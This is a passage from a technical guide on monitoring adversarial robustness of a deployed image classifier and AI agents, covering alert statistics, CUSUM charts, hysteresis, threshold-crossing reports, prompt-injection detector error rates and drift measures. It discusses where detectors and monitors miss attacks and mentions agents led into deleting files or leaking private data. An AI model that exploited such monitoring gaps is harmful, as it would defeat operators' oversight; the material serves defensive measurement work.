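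Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, but repeating each prompt and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For controlled comparisons, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that testers can detect differences several times smaller at the same error rate and power.

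Operators can also check an alert rule directly by running the monthly test several times on an unchanged assistant and counting the false alerts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be false. To see whether the rule detects a real decline, operators can run the test on a deliberately weakened copy, such as one without its usual filter.

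### Rare failures

When no attack succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. A better approach is to calculate the highest true success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. After n attacks without a success, the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks without a success.

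The attacks have to be independent here too. Ten attempts at each of 30 goals may give little more information than 30 independent attacks, and the upper bound is then success on about 10% of similar goals.

An alert at the first success may be too sensitive for rare failures. Suppose the operator of an assistant accepts a success rate of 0.2% and tests 300 independent attacks a month. At that rate, 45% of months would have at least one success. An alert at three or more successes would give a false alarm in 2.3% of months at the accepted rate, but it would also miss a rise to 1% in about 42% of months. For the worst outcomes, such as an agent deleting customer files, somebody should investigate every success, even if the total is below the alert threshold.

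### Cumulative sums for slow decline

A fixed limit applies to each report separately, so it can miss a run of slightly low results. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard for these charts, describes the basic step as subtracting a target from each result and summing the differences.

The tester subtracts a small allowance from the target first, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The statistical software JMP sets the allowance to half the shift that the user wants to detect. For the invented classifier, the target is 62% and the shift to detect is 1.5 points, about one standard error. The allowance is then 0.75 points, and the sum after report t is

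Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + 61.25 − xₜ )

where xₜ is robust accuracy in per cent. A result below 61.25% increases the sum, and a better one reduces it, but never below zero. An alert follows when the sum passes a limit h. Here h is 6 points, about four standard errors.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 62.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
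| Sum | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 2.40 | 3.55 | 4.40 | 5.35 | 6.50 |

Every result in this series is at or above the required 60%, so none reaches the alert limit of 59%. The sum, however, passes 6 in the ninth report. It has been above zero since the second report, which suggests that the decline began around then and gives investigators a starting date.

With these settings, false alerts are about 340 reports apart on average, and a lasting fall of 1.5 points takes about eight reports to detect. A fixed limit with the same false-alarm rate would need about 25 reports to detect the same fall. Raising h to five standard errors increases the average gap between false alerts to about 940 reports, but detection takes ten reports. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a help page for statistical software, describes the same trade-off between h = 4 and h = 5.

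Waiting for eight monthly reports takes eight months, so testers should use a cumulative sum alongside the fixed limits, which catch large falls sooner. The sum also needs a fixed target, because resetting the target after every report removes the shortfalls from the sum. After a release, testers can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero so that it triggers an alert earlier if the new version was weaker from the beginning. In the series above, starting at 3 would bring the alert forward to the seventh report.

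### Hysteresis

A metric close to its limit may cross it repeatedly, and each crossing sends another alert about what is probably the same problem. Hysteresis prevents this with a gap between the value that raises an alert and the value that clears it. Suppose six monthly tests on fresh photographs give these results, and an alert begins at or below 59%:

| Robust accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
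|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hysteresis | – | Alert | Clears | Alert | Clears | – |
| Alert clears at 60.5% | – | Alert | Active | Active | Active | Clears |

Without hysteresis, the service owner gets two alerts and two misleading messages that the alert has cleared. A rise from 58.8% to 59.3% is a third of a standard error and no sign of recovery. If the alert clears only at 60.5% or higher, the owner gets one alert, which lasts four months.

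The gap between the alert limit and the clearing value should be about as large as the chance variation between reports. Here it is 1.5 points, or one standard error. A much larger gap would keep alerts active long after a repair. If the clearing value were 63%, above the baseline of 62%, a fully repaired classifier would reach it in only about a quarter of tests. Hysteresis doesn't prevent the first false alert, so it can't replace a suitable limit.

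### 3GPP's generic threshold monitor

Telecom operators can use an existing format for such alerts. ETSI's *Generic Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP); Information Service (IS)* (2026), a 3GPP specification, includes a general-purpose threshold monitor. The monitor wasn't designed for adversarial robustness, but it accepts metrics that 3GPP hasn't defined, as long as their names are defined elsewhere and the system hosting the monitor supports them.

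Each threshold specifies one or more metrics, a direction, a value and, optionally, a hysteresis. 3GPP's data schema allows the directions UP, DOWN and UP_AND_DOWN. An alert is needed when robust accuracy falls (DOWN) or an attack success rate rises (UP). One monitor can hold several thresholds, so an operator could set a warning for robust accuracy at one value and a more serious alert at a lower one. The monitor has a monitoring period, which would be a month here.

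A falling metric triggers the threshold at the threshold value minus the hysteresis, and a rising one at the value plus the hysteresis. To raise an alert at 59% and clear it at 60.5%, the operator sets a value of 59.75, a hysteresis of 0.75 and the direction UP_AND_DOWN. Setting a value of 59 and a hysteresis of 1.5 would delay the alert until the metric fell to 57.5%.

According to the monitor's definition, hysteresis should prevent repeated triggering, but the definition doesn't explicitly require the metric to reach the upper limit before a second downward alert. A supplier could therefore build a monitor that sends another alert when robust accuracy falls from 59.3% to 58.9%. Before relying on the monitor, the operator should run the six results above through it to check for this. A threshold without hysteresis triggers as soon as the metric reaches the set value. The classifier meets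 its requirement with exactly 600 photographs, so the operator should set such a threshold to 599.

When a metric crosses a threshold, subscribers receive a notification, whose fields appear in ETSI's *Management and orchestration; Generic management services* (2025). For the fall to 58.8% they could contain:

| Field | Status | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class and instance of the monitored object | Mandatory | Image classifier, production service |
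| Notification ID and type | Mandatory | 4711, threshold crossing |
| Time of the crossing | Mandatory | Date and time of the test result |
| Name of the sending system | Mandatory | Monitoring server |
| Metric name | Mandatory | Robust accuracy, frozen suite 3, 8/255, fresh photographs |
| Observed value | Mandatory | 58.8 |
| Direction | Mandatory | DOWN |
| Threshold value | Mandatory | 59.75 |
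| Monitoring period | Mandatory | One month |
| Hysteresis | Optional | 0.75 |
| Sequence number and subscription ID | Conditional | 12, service owner's subscription |
| Additional text | Optional | Free text from the supplier |

If the supplier leaves out the hysteresis, readers may think the alert limit was 59.75%. The notification also has no fields for the model version, number of photographs, previous value or uncertainty, so these would have to go into the additional text or a separate report.

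The time in an alert can also mislead readers. According to 3GPP's *F.2 Threshold crossing notifications triggering for measurements that are not cumulative counters*, the monitor sends the notification at the end of the monitoring period, and the time field shows when in that period the crossing occurred. For a monthly attack test, the time field shows at best the date of the test, not the date the classifier became weaker.

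A lack of notifications doesn't prove that all is well, because the monitor may be off or a message may have been lost. ETSI's specification provides sequence numbers, which reveal gaps, and regular "heartbeat" messages, which confirm that the connection works. Neither shows whether the attack test ran, so an operator should add an alert for a test result that is more than a day or two late.

### What a threshold-crossing report contains

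The notification tells people that a metric has crossed a limit. A threshold-crossing report gives them enough information to decide what to do, without having to look up the last periodic report. It should contain:

1. The limit, and whether it comes from a requirement or from past variation.
2. The new value and the previous one, as counts, with the direction that counts as better.
3. The model version, the system around it, the test inputs, the attack suite and the attacker's budget.
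4. The date of the test and of the last one that met the limit.
5. Every known change between those dates.
6. The evidence that the decline is not due to chance or a faulty test.
7. What nobody knows yet, including the cause.
8. The decision needed, the person responsible and the deadline.
9. The value at which the alert clears.
10. Where to find the evidence.

Suppose the developers of the invented classifier release version 6 in late October as an urgent fix, without an attack test. The scheduled run in November then produces the 590 correct photographs from the paired comparison above:

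| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Sent on 3 November 2026 at 09:30. Robust accuracy is below the required minimum. |
| Limit | At least 600 of 1,000 photographs correct under the frozen suite. Below this, the service owner considers the service unacceptable without extra checks. |
| Result | 590 correct, or 59% (October: 620). Higher is better. |
| Without attack | 940 correct (October: 940). |
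| System | Version 6, live since 29 October, with no filter in front of it. Tested on a copy; 50 of 50 replayed attacks also worked on the live service. |
| Attacker | Wants any wrong answer, has full access to the model, and can change every brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. |
| Dates | Tested on 2 November. Version 5 met the limit on 1 October. |
| Known changes | Version 6 replaced version 5. Same photographs, attacks and settings as in October. |
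| Evidence | 45 photographs newly vulnerable, 15 newly resistant. Chance would produce such an uneven split about once in 10,000 comparisons. On similar photographs, the fall is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 points. A recount from the saved files also gave 590. |
| Not yet known | The cause; the result under the refreshed suite, due on 4 November; whether anyone has exploited the weakness. |
| Decision | The service owner decides by 17:00 today whether staff should check all decisions worth more than €500. If the service owner is absent, the deputy decides. |
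| Clears at | 610 or more correct under the frozen suite. |
| Evidence files | Run 2026-11, kept by the testing team. |

The report doesn't name a cause. Version 6 is an obvious candidate, but blaming it before anyone has investigated could stop people from looking for other causes. The report should also include the unchanged result without an attack, because it explains why customers haven't complained.

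The testers send this report as soon as they have checked the count, while the refreshed suite is still running. They can add its result the next day under the same alert number. When a later test reaches 610, everyone who received the alert should get a short message with the new count and the reason for the recovery, so that nobody keeps extra checks longer than necessary.

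## Signals from live traffic between scheduled tests

Between scheduled tests, an operator still has a record of each live request, including the input, the model's answer and scores, the time and the account. The operator can use this record to detect contradictory answers, suspicious inputs and changes in what customers send, often within seconds or days, but can't use it to measure robust accuracy.

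### Similar inputs with different answers

If two almost identical photographs get different classes, at least one answer is probably wrong, and an operator can notice this without knowing the correct one. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present a tool called Clemont that looks for such pairs. For a classifier, it checks this property:

if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then the model gives xᵢ and xⱼ the same class, for all inputs i and j received so far

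Here d is the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance at which they count as similar. An attack test searches all changes within the budget, but this property covers only inputs that arrived. A violation proves that the model isn't robust everywhere, but a month without violations proves little, because the model may not have received two similar inputs. Some violations are unavoidable, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two classes. Operators should therefore track the rate of violations, not just whether one has occurred.

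The simplest monitor compares each new input with every stored one, which takes longer as the history grows. An index can speed up the search. A k-d tree, for example, repeatedly splits the stored inputs into two groups by a single value, such as the brightness of one pixel, so that the search can skip groups that are too far away. Most indexes are hard to update with new inputs, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a short list, compares each new input with them directly, and rebuilds the index when the list is full.

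With a per-pixel budget, two images are similar only if no brightness value differs between them by more than the budget. Clemont can therefore split the images into parts, search the parts in parallel, and keep only the stored images that match in every part.

### Detection results, speed and memory

Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst models on *RobustBench* for each of three image datasets. They fed each model a sequence of images, some of them adversarially altered. The times and memory below are for a k-d tree, first with one thread and then with 16.

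| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the sequence | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest distance | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Violations, worst model | 94.8% | 34.4% | 76.7% |
| Violations, best model | 19.6% | 31.6% | 18.6% |
| Time per image | 6 ms; 2 ms | 32 ms; 10 ms | 38 s; 0.6 s |
| Memory | 2.9 GB; 1.9 GB | 2.9 GB; 1.9 GB | 75 GB; 65 GB |

The paper lists the first rate as 0.948 in a column headed with a percent sign, but the values make sense only as fractions of the altered images. As fractions, they agree with ordinary attack tests. The undefended CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, so attacks changed a correct answer for 94.8% of images. For the best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives 93.68% − 73.71% = 20.0%, close to the monitor's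 19.6%.

The monitor could find these violations only because the sequence also contained the originals, or images very close to them. Live traffic often lacks the original, so the measured violation rate can be far lower than the attack success rate.

The violation rate is also a poor measure of a model's quality, since a model that gave every image the same label would have a rate of zero. An attack can only turn correct answers into wrong ones, so a model that makes many mistakes without an attack has fewer correct answers to lose. On CIFAR-100, the violation rates of the best and worst models differed by less than three percentage points.

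Direct comparison was faster than any index on these fairly short sequences. In a separate test with 10.5 million entries of 12 or 24 values each, another kind of index was fastest when entries had few values and the allowed distance was large. The monitor uses only inputs and answers, so the size of the model doesn't affect it. An 8 GB laptop was enough for everything except ImageNet, which needed a machine with 256 GB.

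The invented classifier receives 100,000 images a month, or one every 26 seconds on average. At ImageNet size, a search that takes 0.6 seconds would keep up with this traffic, but one that takes 38 seconds would fall behind. Memory is a bigger problem, because the 65 GB in the table covers only 10,000 images. The operator could discard older images, but would then miss pairs that are far apart in time.

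Another option is to compare images by their content rather than their pixels. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues did this by using a separate network to turn each image into 384 numbers. When they added disturbances such as fog and frost, the violation rate in most cases fell as the disturbance got worse, probably because badly disturbed images no longer counted as similar to their originals. An operator could mistake this fall for an improvement.

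### What a violation means without a label

A classifier may label one photograph of a parcel "damaged" and a similar one "intact". Either label may be wrong, and both are wrong if the photographs actually show an envelope. Both could be right if a small tear appeared between the two photographs. The disagreement also doesn't show that anyone attacked the classifier, because a customer may have photographed the parcel twice, with slightly different camera noise.

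Clemont returns every earlier input that conflicts with the new one, so a person can label the photographs. Until that is done, the operator does not know whether the model made a mistake, and the operator needs further evidence before calling a confirmed mistake an attack.

The number of violations depends on how many similar inputs arrive. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 100,000 photographs are similar to an earlier one, and the model gives 12 of those a different class from their match. If customers start sending most photographs twice, violations could rise to several hundred without any change in the model. The operator should therefore divide the number of violations by the number of inputs that are similar to an earlier one (12 of 2,000, or 0.6%) and report both counts.

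### Detectors for suspicious inputs

Other tools score how suspicious each input looks. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) uses a proof method to calculate a robustness radius for each live input, then separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones, which may be adversarial, by their radius. For language models, a detector is usually a smaller model that screens text for injected instructions.

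Like the judges in jailbreak tests, a detector can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. *DataSentinel* (2025) warns that developers may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured both kinds of error for 15 prompt-injection detectors. He replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which gave him tool outputs that he knew to be harmless. He then inserted published attacks and replayed the calls. A third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions. These are the results for five of the detectors:

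| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

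The false alarm figures are for each detector's default setting. For the figures on attacks caught, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in the same set.

A detector's false alarm rate on one of the two sets of agent tasks, BIPIA and AgentDojo, was a good guide to its rate on the other, but its detection rate was not. PIGuard ranked first at catching attacks on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks in Liu's test. Operators therefore can't rely on a published detection rate unless the test inputs resembled their own traffic. Liu's rates are also optimistic, because he chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used in the test and none of the attacks targeted a particular detector.

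False alarms add up over a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, but 69.1% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message that a password had been updated.

Low detector scores can also mislead. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines real attacks that a detector rates as unlikely to be attacks and that the system behind it then treats as safe. An operator should record low-scoring inputs as "not flagged" rather than "safe".

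### Detectors for sequences of queries

An attacker without access to a model's internals usually has to send it many similar inputs, so some detectors look at sequences of queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, point out that a surveillance camera also sends many similar images. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries, then checks how the model's class probabilities change over time. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities are correlated in a way that Lee, Fang and Chang don't expect to see with ordinary camera frames.

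Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 100% and a false positive rate of at most 6% on sequences that mixed ordinary and adversarial queries, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. At a 6% false positive rate, an operator who checked the sequences of 1,000 honest accounts would still get 60 false alarms a day if the checks ran daily. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) proves for a simplified model that lowering the false positive rate also lowers the highest detection rate such a detector can achieve.

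### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of a million requests are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. It catches 9.5 attacks on average and raises 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false alarms. Only about one alert in 1,050 is an attack. In general, the share of alerts that are real attacks is

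TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. The same detector looks very different when attacks are common:

| Attacks per million requests | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

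Published tests often use proportions like the one in the last row. *MalProtect* (2023), for example, tests detectors for malware classifiers on traffic in which 10% to 90% of queries are adversarial. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that keeping false positives low matters more than avoiding missed attacks, because most inputs in practice are harmless.

For half of the alerts in the first row to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests. By the rule of three, demonstrating a false-alarm rate that low would take more than 300,000 harmless test requests with no false alarms. Liu's τ-bench set had 1,533 harmless outputs, so a detector that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms in a million requests.

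If each alert takes two minutes to check, 10,000 alerts take 333 hours. Checking a random sample of 200 would probably find no attacks. Reviewers do better to start with accounts that have several alerts in a short time, since unrelated false alarms are less likely to occur together in one account. False alarms can still cluster in an account if a customer regularly sends an unusual but harmless kind of document.

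The total number of alerts is also hard to interpret. If false alarms are independent, a count of around 10,000 typically varies by about 100 by chance, so ten extra attacks would not stand out. A rise to 10,500 would be more than chance variation, but an increase in the false alarm rate from 1.00% to 1.05% could cause it. Small technical details can have much larger effects. One detector in Liu's study flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when their source was given as "other" and 4.4% when it was given as a tool result.

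Confirmed attacks don't give a general robustness figure either. If reviewers confirm 20 attacks and the model gave a wrong answer to six, the 30% success rate applies only to the kinds of attack the detector can catch.

### Drift statistics

A drift statistic compares the distribution of recent inputs with an earlier one, such as that of the training data. Besides the total variation distance, two common choices are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance. For categories with live shares pᵢ and training shares qᵢ, they are

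KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Both are zero when the distributions are identical. In the earlier example, 70% of the training photographs show daylight and 30% night, while live traffic is split evenly. This gives

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

H = √( ½ · [(0.707 − 0.837)² + (0.707 − 0.548)²] ) = 0.145

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and is 0.082 if P and Q are swapped. It becomes infinite if live traffic contains a category that the training data lacked, even if only 1% of photographs belong to it. The Hellinger distance is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1. If 1% of live photographs were infrared, a category absent from training, and the other categories kept the same relative proportions as in training, the Hellinger distance would be only 0.07. An operator should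 therefore report new categories separately.

The statistics describe only the features that someone chose to count. If a new camera makes all photographs bluer, the shares of day and night photographs stay the same, and so do both values.

### Drift and robustness can change separately

Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 30% to 50%, as in the example. The effect on the invented classifier depends on how robust it is on each kind of photograph:

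| Robust accuracy, daylight | Robust accuracy, night | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 65% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| 59% | 69% | 62% | 64% |

The Hellinger distance is 0.145 in all three cases, but robust accuracy stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the third.

Robustness can also fall while the inputs stay the same, for example after a model update. Li and colleagues measured both effects in 706 models. For CIFAR-10 models trained for a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points when the images shifted and the attack stayed the same, and by the same average when the images stayed the same and the attacks were of kinds not used in training. A drift statistic would detect nothing in the second case. Some of those attacks had a larger budget, which explains part of the fall.

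Drift can also change the correct answers while the inputs stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) notes that methods based only on inputs can't track such changes when labels arrive late, and may not distinguish them from harmless shifts.

The loss of robust accuracy varies greatly with the kind of drift and the model. In the study by Li and colleagues, fog lowered the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by an average of 30 points and Gaussian noise lowered it by only 9, but one model lost 46 points under the same noise. An operator can't use the average to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

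Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on several kinds of images and attacked them on a kind they had never seen, with a budget of 2/255. These are two of the results for models trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images:

| Image set | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen | Robust accuracy, familiar → unseen |
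|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in different places) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% |

On PACS, most of the loss came from ordinary errors, and adversarial accuracy fell only from about 82% to 75%. On TerraIncognita, it fell from about 74% to 14%. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to unseen kinds of images, which is reasonable for PACS but hardly for TerraIncognita.

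They also found that the visual similarity of the familiar and unseen images, measured with the Fréchet inception distance, was a poor predictor of how much robustness carried over. This distance compares features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. The finding is good evidence against using the size of a drift statistic to estimate lost robustness, though they didn't test the two statistics defined above.

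### When to run a test and when to raise an alert

A live signal should trigger an unscheduled robustness test when it suggests that the last test result no longer applies. It should raise an alert directly when it shows harm that has already happened or an attack that may still be in progress.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One flagged input, or one pair of similar inputs with different answers | Record it and check a sample each week |
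| Violation rate among similar inputs clearly above its usual range | Label the pairs, then run a test if the model was wrong more often than before |
| Drift statistic above its limit, or a new category of input | Run a test on newly labelled recent inputs |
| Sudden change in the number of detector alerts | Check for changes in format or software, then review the accounts with the most alerts |
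| Many similar queries from one account, with answers that suggest a search for errors | Raise an alert |
| A confirmed attack that succeeded, such as an agent sending private data to a stranger | Raise an alert, then test similar attacks |
| No data from a monitor | Raise an alert about the monitor |

A test prompted by drift has to use recent photographs, because the original 1,000 can't reveal its effect.

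The operator can set a more useful drift limit by recording robust accuracy separately for each category. If robust accuracy is 65% on daylight photographs and 55% on night photographs, the expected overall figure falls to the required minimum of 60% when half of the photographs show night. A test should start before that point, perhaps when night photographs make up 45% of the total. This estimate works only for categories in the test set, so a new category should prompt a test even if it contains few photographs.

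False triggers cost money too. If a drift check runs daily and crosses its limit by chance on 1% of days, it will prompt about four unnecessary tests a year, or €1,600 at €400 each, plus the cost of labelling. Requiring the statistic to stay above the limit for several days reduces this cost, and the delay is usually acceptable because drift alone doesn't mean anyone is attacking. A confirmed successful attack should raise an alert without this delay.

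## Acting on a threshold-crossing report

When the November alert arrives, the service owner knows that the invented classifier got 590 of 1,000 photographs right under attack, ten fewer than the required minimum, but not why. The response has seven steps:

1. Confirm the measurement.
2. Find the cause.
3. Estimate the exposure, meaning how much harm attackers could do or have already done.
4. Contain the harm with a temporary measure.
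5. Correct the weakness, or accept it.
6. Test again.
7. Close the alert and record what happened.

Containment can't always wait for the first three steps. A full repeat of the test takes a day, but the owner has to decide about staff checks by 17:00. If the alert turns out to be false, a day of checks does little harm. If an agent can delete customer files, the operator should remove that permission before investigating.

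### Confirming the measurement

The testers recounted the result from the saved files before sending the alert, but a recount can't reveal a mistake in how they ran the test. They should now repeat the run with the same random seeds, which should give exactly 590, and then with different seeds to see how much the result varies with the seed. They should also compare the hashes of the model, photographs, attack suite and settings with those from October.

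Suppose this comparison shows that the scheduled test used the refreshed suite, although the alert listed the frozen one. Someone had already loaded the attacks for the refreshed run planned for 4 November. Repeating the run with the same files would have given 590 again and hidden the error.

For a language model, the testers should also check whether the judge has changed. Suppose the attack success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 3%. The testers can have the current judge re-score the 5,000 answers they saved last month. If it now counts 150 successes instead of 100, the change in the judge is enough to explain the whole rise.

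### Finding the cause

As in October, the testers run both versions against both suites:

| Robust accuracy | Frozen suite | Refreshed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 (old) | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Version 6 (new) | 61.5% | 59.0% |

The total fall is 3.0 points, or 30 photographs. The update accounts for 5 of these under the frozen suite and 4 under the refreshed suite. The newer attacks account for 26 on version 5 and 25 on version 6. Better attacks therefore account for about five sixths of the fall, whichever change the testers count first. Version 5 scored 608 under October's refreshed suite but scores 594 now because the suite has since gained another attack.

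A rollback to version 5 would recover only 4 of the 30 photographs, leaving the result still below 600, and the gain may not carry over to other photographs. If version 5 resists the refreshed suite on 22 photographs where version 6 fails, and fails on 18 where version 6 resists it, the paired test gives z = 4/√40, or 0.6, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

If the two middle results had been swapped, with version 6 at 59.4% under the frozen suite and version 5 at 61.5% under the refreshed one, the update would have caused most of the fall, and a rollback would have recovered 25 photographs.

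These four runs take less work than they seem to, because the testers already have version 5's frozen result from October and the refreshed run on version 6 includes the frozen attacks. They only still have to run the newer attacks on version 5's 620 survivors.

The test inputs and the system around the model can also change the figure. It is usually enough to start from the October configuration and change one of the four causes at a time. This takes four runs besides the October and November ones, whereas trying every combination of old and new would take 16 in all. If the four resulting changes in the figure don't add up to the total fall, two of the causes probably interact, for example a new filter that works badly with the new model.

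The required minimum applies to the frozen suite, where version 6 scores 615, so the classifier meets its requirement and also exceeds the clearing value of 610. The testers therefore have to correct the alert and tell everyone who received it. But the operator should now apply the minimum to the refreshed suite as well, which would have been safer from the start, and keep the alert open because version 6 fails there. Version 5 would also have failed on the refreshed suite.

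### Estimating the exposure

Under the operator's earlier assumptions of 50 adversarial photographs a month and €200 per wrong answer, the expected monthly loss at 59% robust accuracy is 50 × 0.41 × €200 = €4,100, just above the limit of €4,000. At 62% it was €3,800. The fall in accuracy adds about €300 a month to the expected loss if attackers choose photographs at random. If they submit only photographs that they know will fool the classifier, all 50 attacks succeed and the loss is €10,000, as it would have been in October.

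Version 5 has almost the same weakness as version 6, so the exposure began before version 6 was released on 29 October. The day the new attack became public is a more useful starting date. Staff can relabel the most valuable decisions made since that day. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true share of errors among such decisions is probably below 1%. If they find several errors that benefited the same customer, the operator may be dealing with a real attack.

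### Comparing the responses

| Response | Effect on the invented classifier | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to version 5 | 594 photographs correct instead of 590 | Loses the urgent fix in version 6 |
| Restrict inputs or functions | Same robust accuracy, fewer attempts; half as many would halve the expected loss | Inconveniences honest customers |
| Use a fallback without machine learning, such as a barcode or a weight limit | Altered pixels in the photograph can't fool it | Handles only some decisions |
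| Have staff check decisions worth more than €500 | Corrects most errors in those decisions | 33 hours a month for 1,000 photographs at two minutes each |
| Retrain on adversarial examples | Perhaps 640 photographs correct | Takes weeks and may lower clean accuracy |
| Accept the risk | None | An expected €4,100 a month, or more |

Staff checks suit this threat model well because a reviewer can still see the original object and label it correctly. Reviewers would be less reliable against cropping or masking. A fallback can also start automatically, as in Nokia's example of a program that stops using a predictor when its inputs become unreliable.

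Retraining affects customers who have nothing to do with an attack, although it looks like the most thorough solution. On RobustBench, the hardened models in Bunzel's collection had clean accuracy about seven points lower on average than the undefended model. Suppose retraining raises the invented classifier's robust accuracy from 59% to 64% but lowers its clean accuracy from 94% to 92%. The 50 attacks would cause 2.5 fewer errors a month, which saves €500. The other 100,000 or so photographs would produce about 2,000 more errors, so retraining saves money overall only if an ordinary error costs less than €0.25.

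Accepting the risk is a legitimate choice if a named person makes it, writes down the reason and sets a date to review the decision. Without a date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

### When a more robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for a more robust model. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. In their model, every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one makes no more errors under attack than it does normally. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

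z = A · p

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. For the invented classifier, with 50 attacks among 100,000 photographs, the largest acceptable loss is 0.047 points. Real robust models do much worse under attack than assumed here, so the actual limit is stricter.

The calculation leaves out the cost of training. If training costs D per prediction, an error has to cost at least D / (A · p − z) for the robust model to pay for itself. Suppose training costs $100,000 and the model makes ten million predictions, so D is one cent. With the same 95% and 1%, and a loss of 0.5 points, an error has to cost at least $2.22. Raff and colleagues put the extra computing for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the ordinary amount. That seems high for adversarial training alone,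 since ten PGD steps per training image require only about eleven times as many gradient calculations. Larger networks and extra data could account for the rest.

The result depends heavily on assuming that errors under attack cost the same as ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, their full formula allows the robust model to lose 48 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. An operator therefore needs to estimate both costs before using the simple rule.

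They recommend reducing p by other means, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding rules written by people, or retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate the largest plausible p. Sampling works poorly when attacks are rare. If staff check 1,000 photographs from the invented classifier and find no errors, p is probably below 0.3%, but that still allows 300 attacks a month.

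### The cases behind the argument

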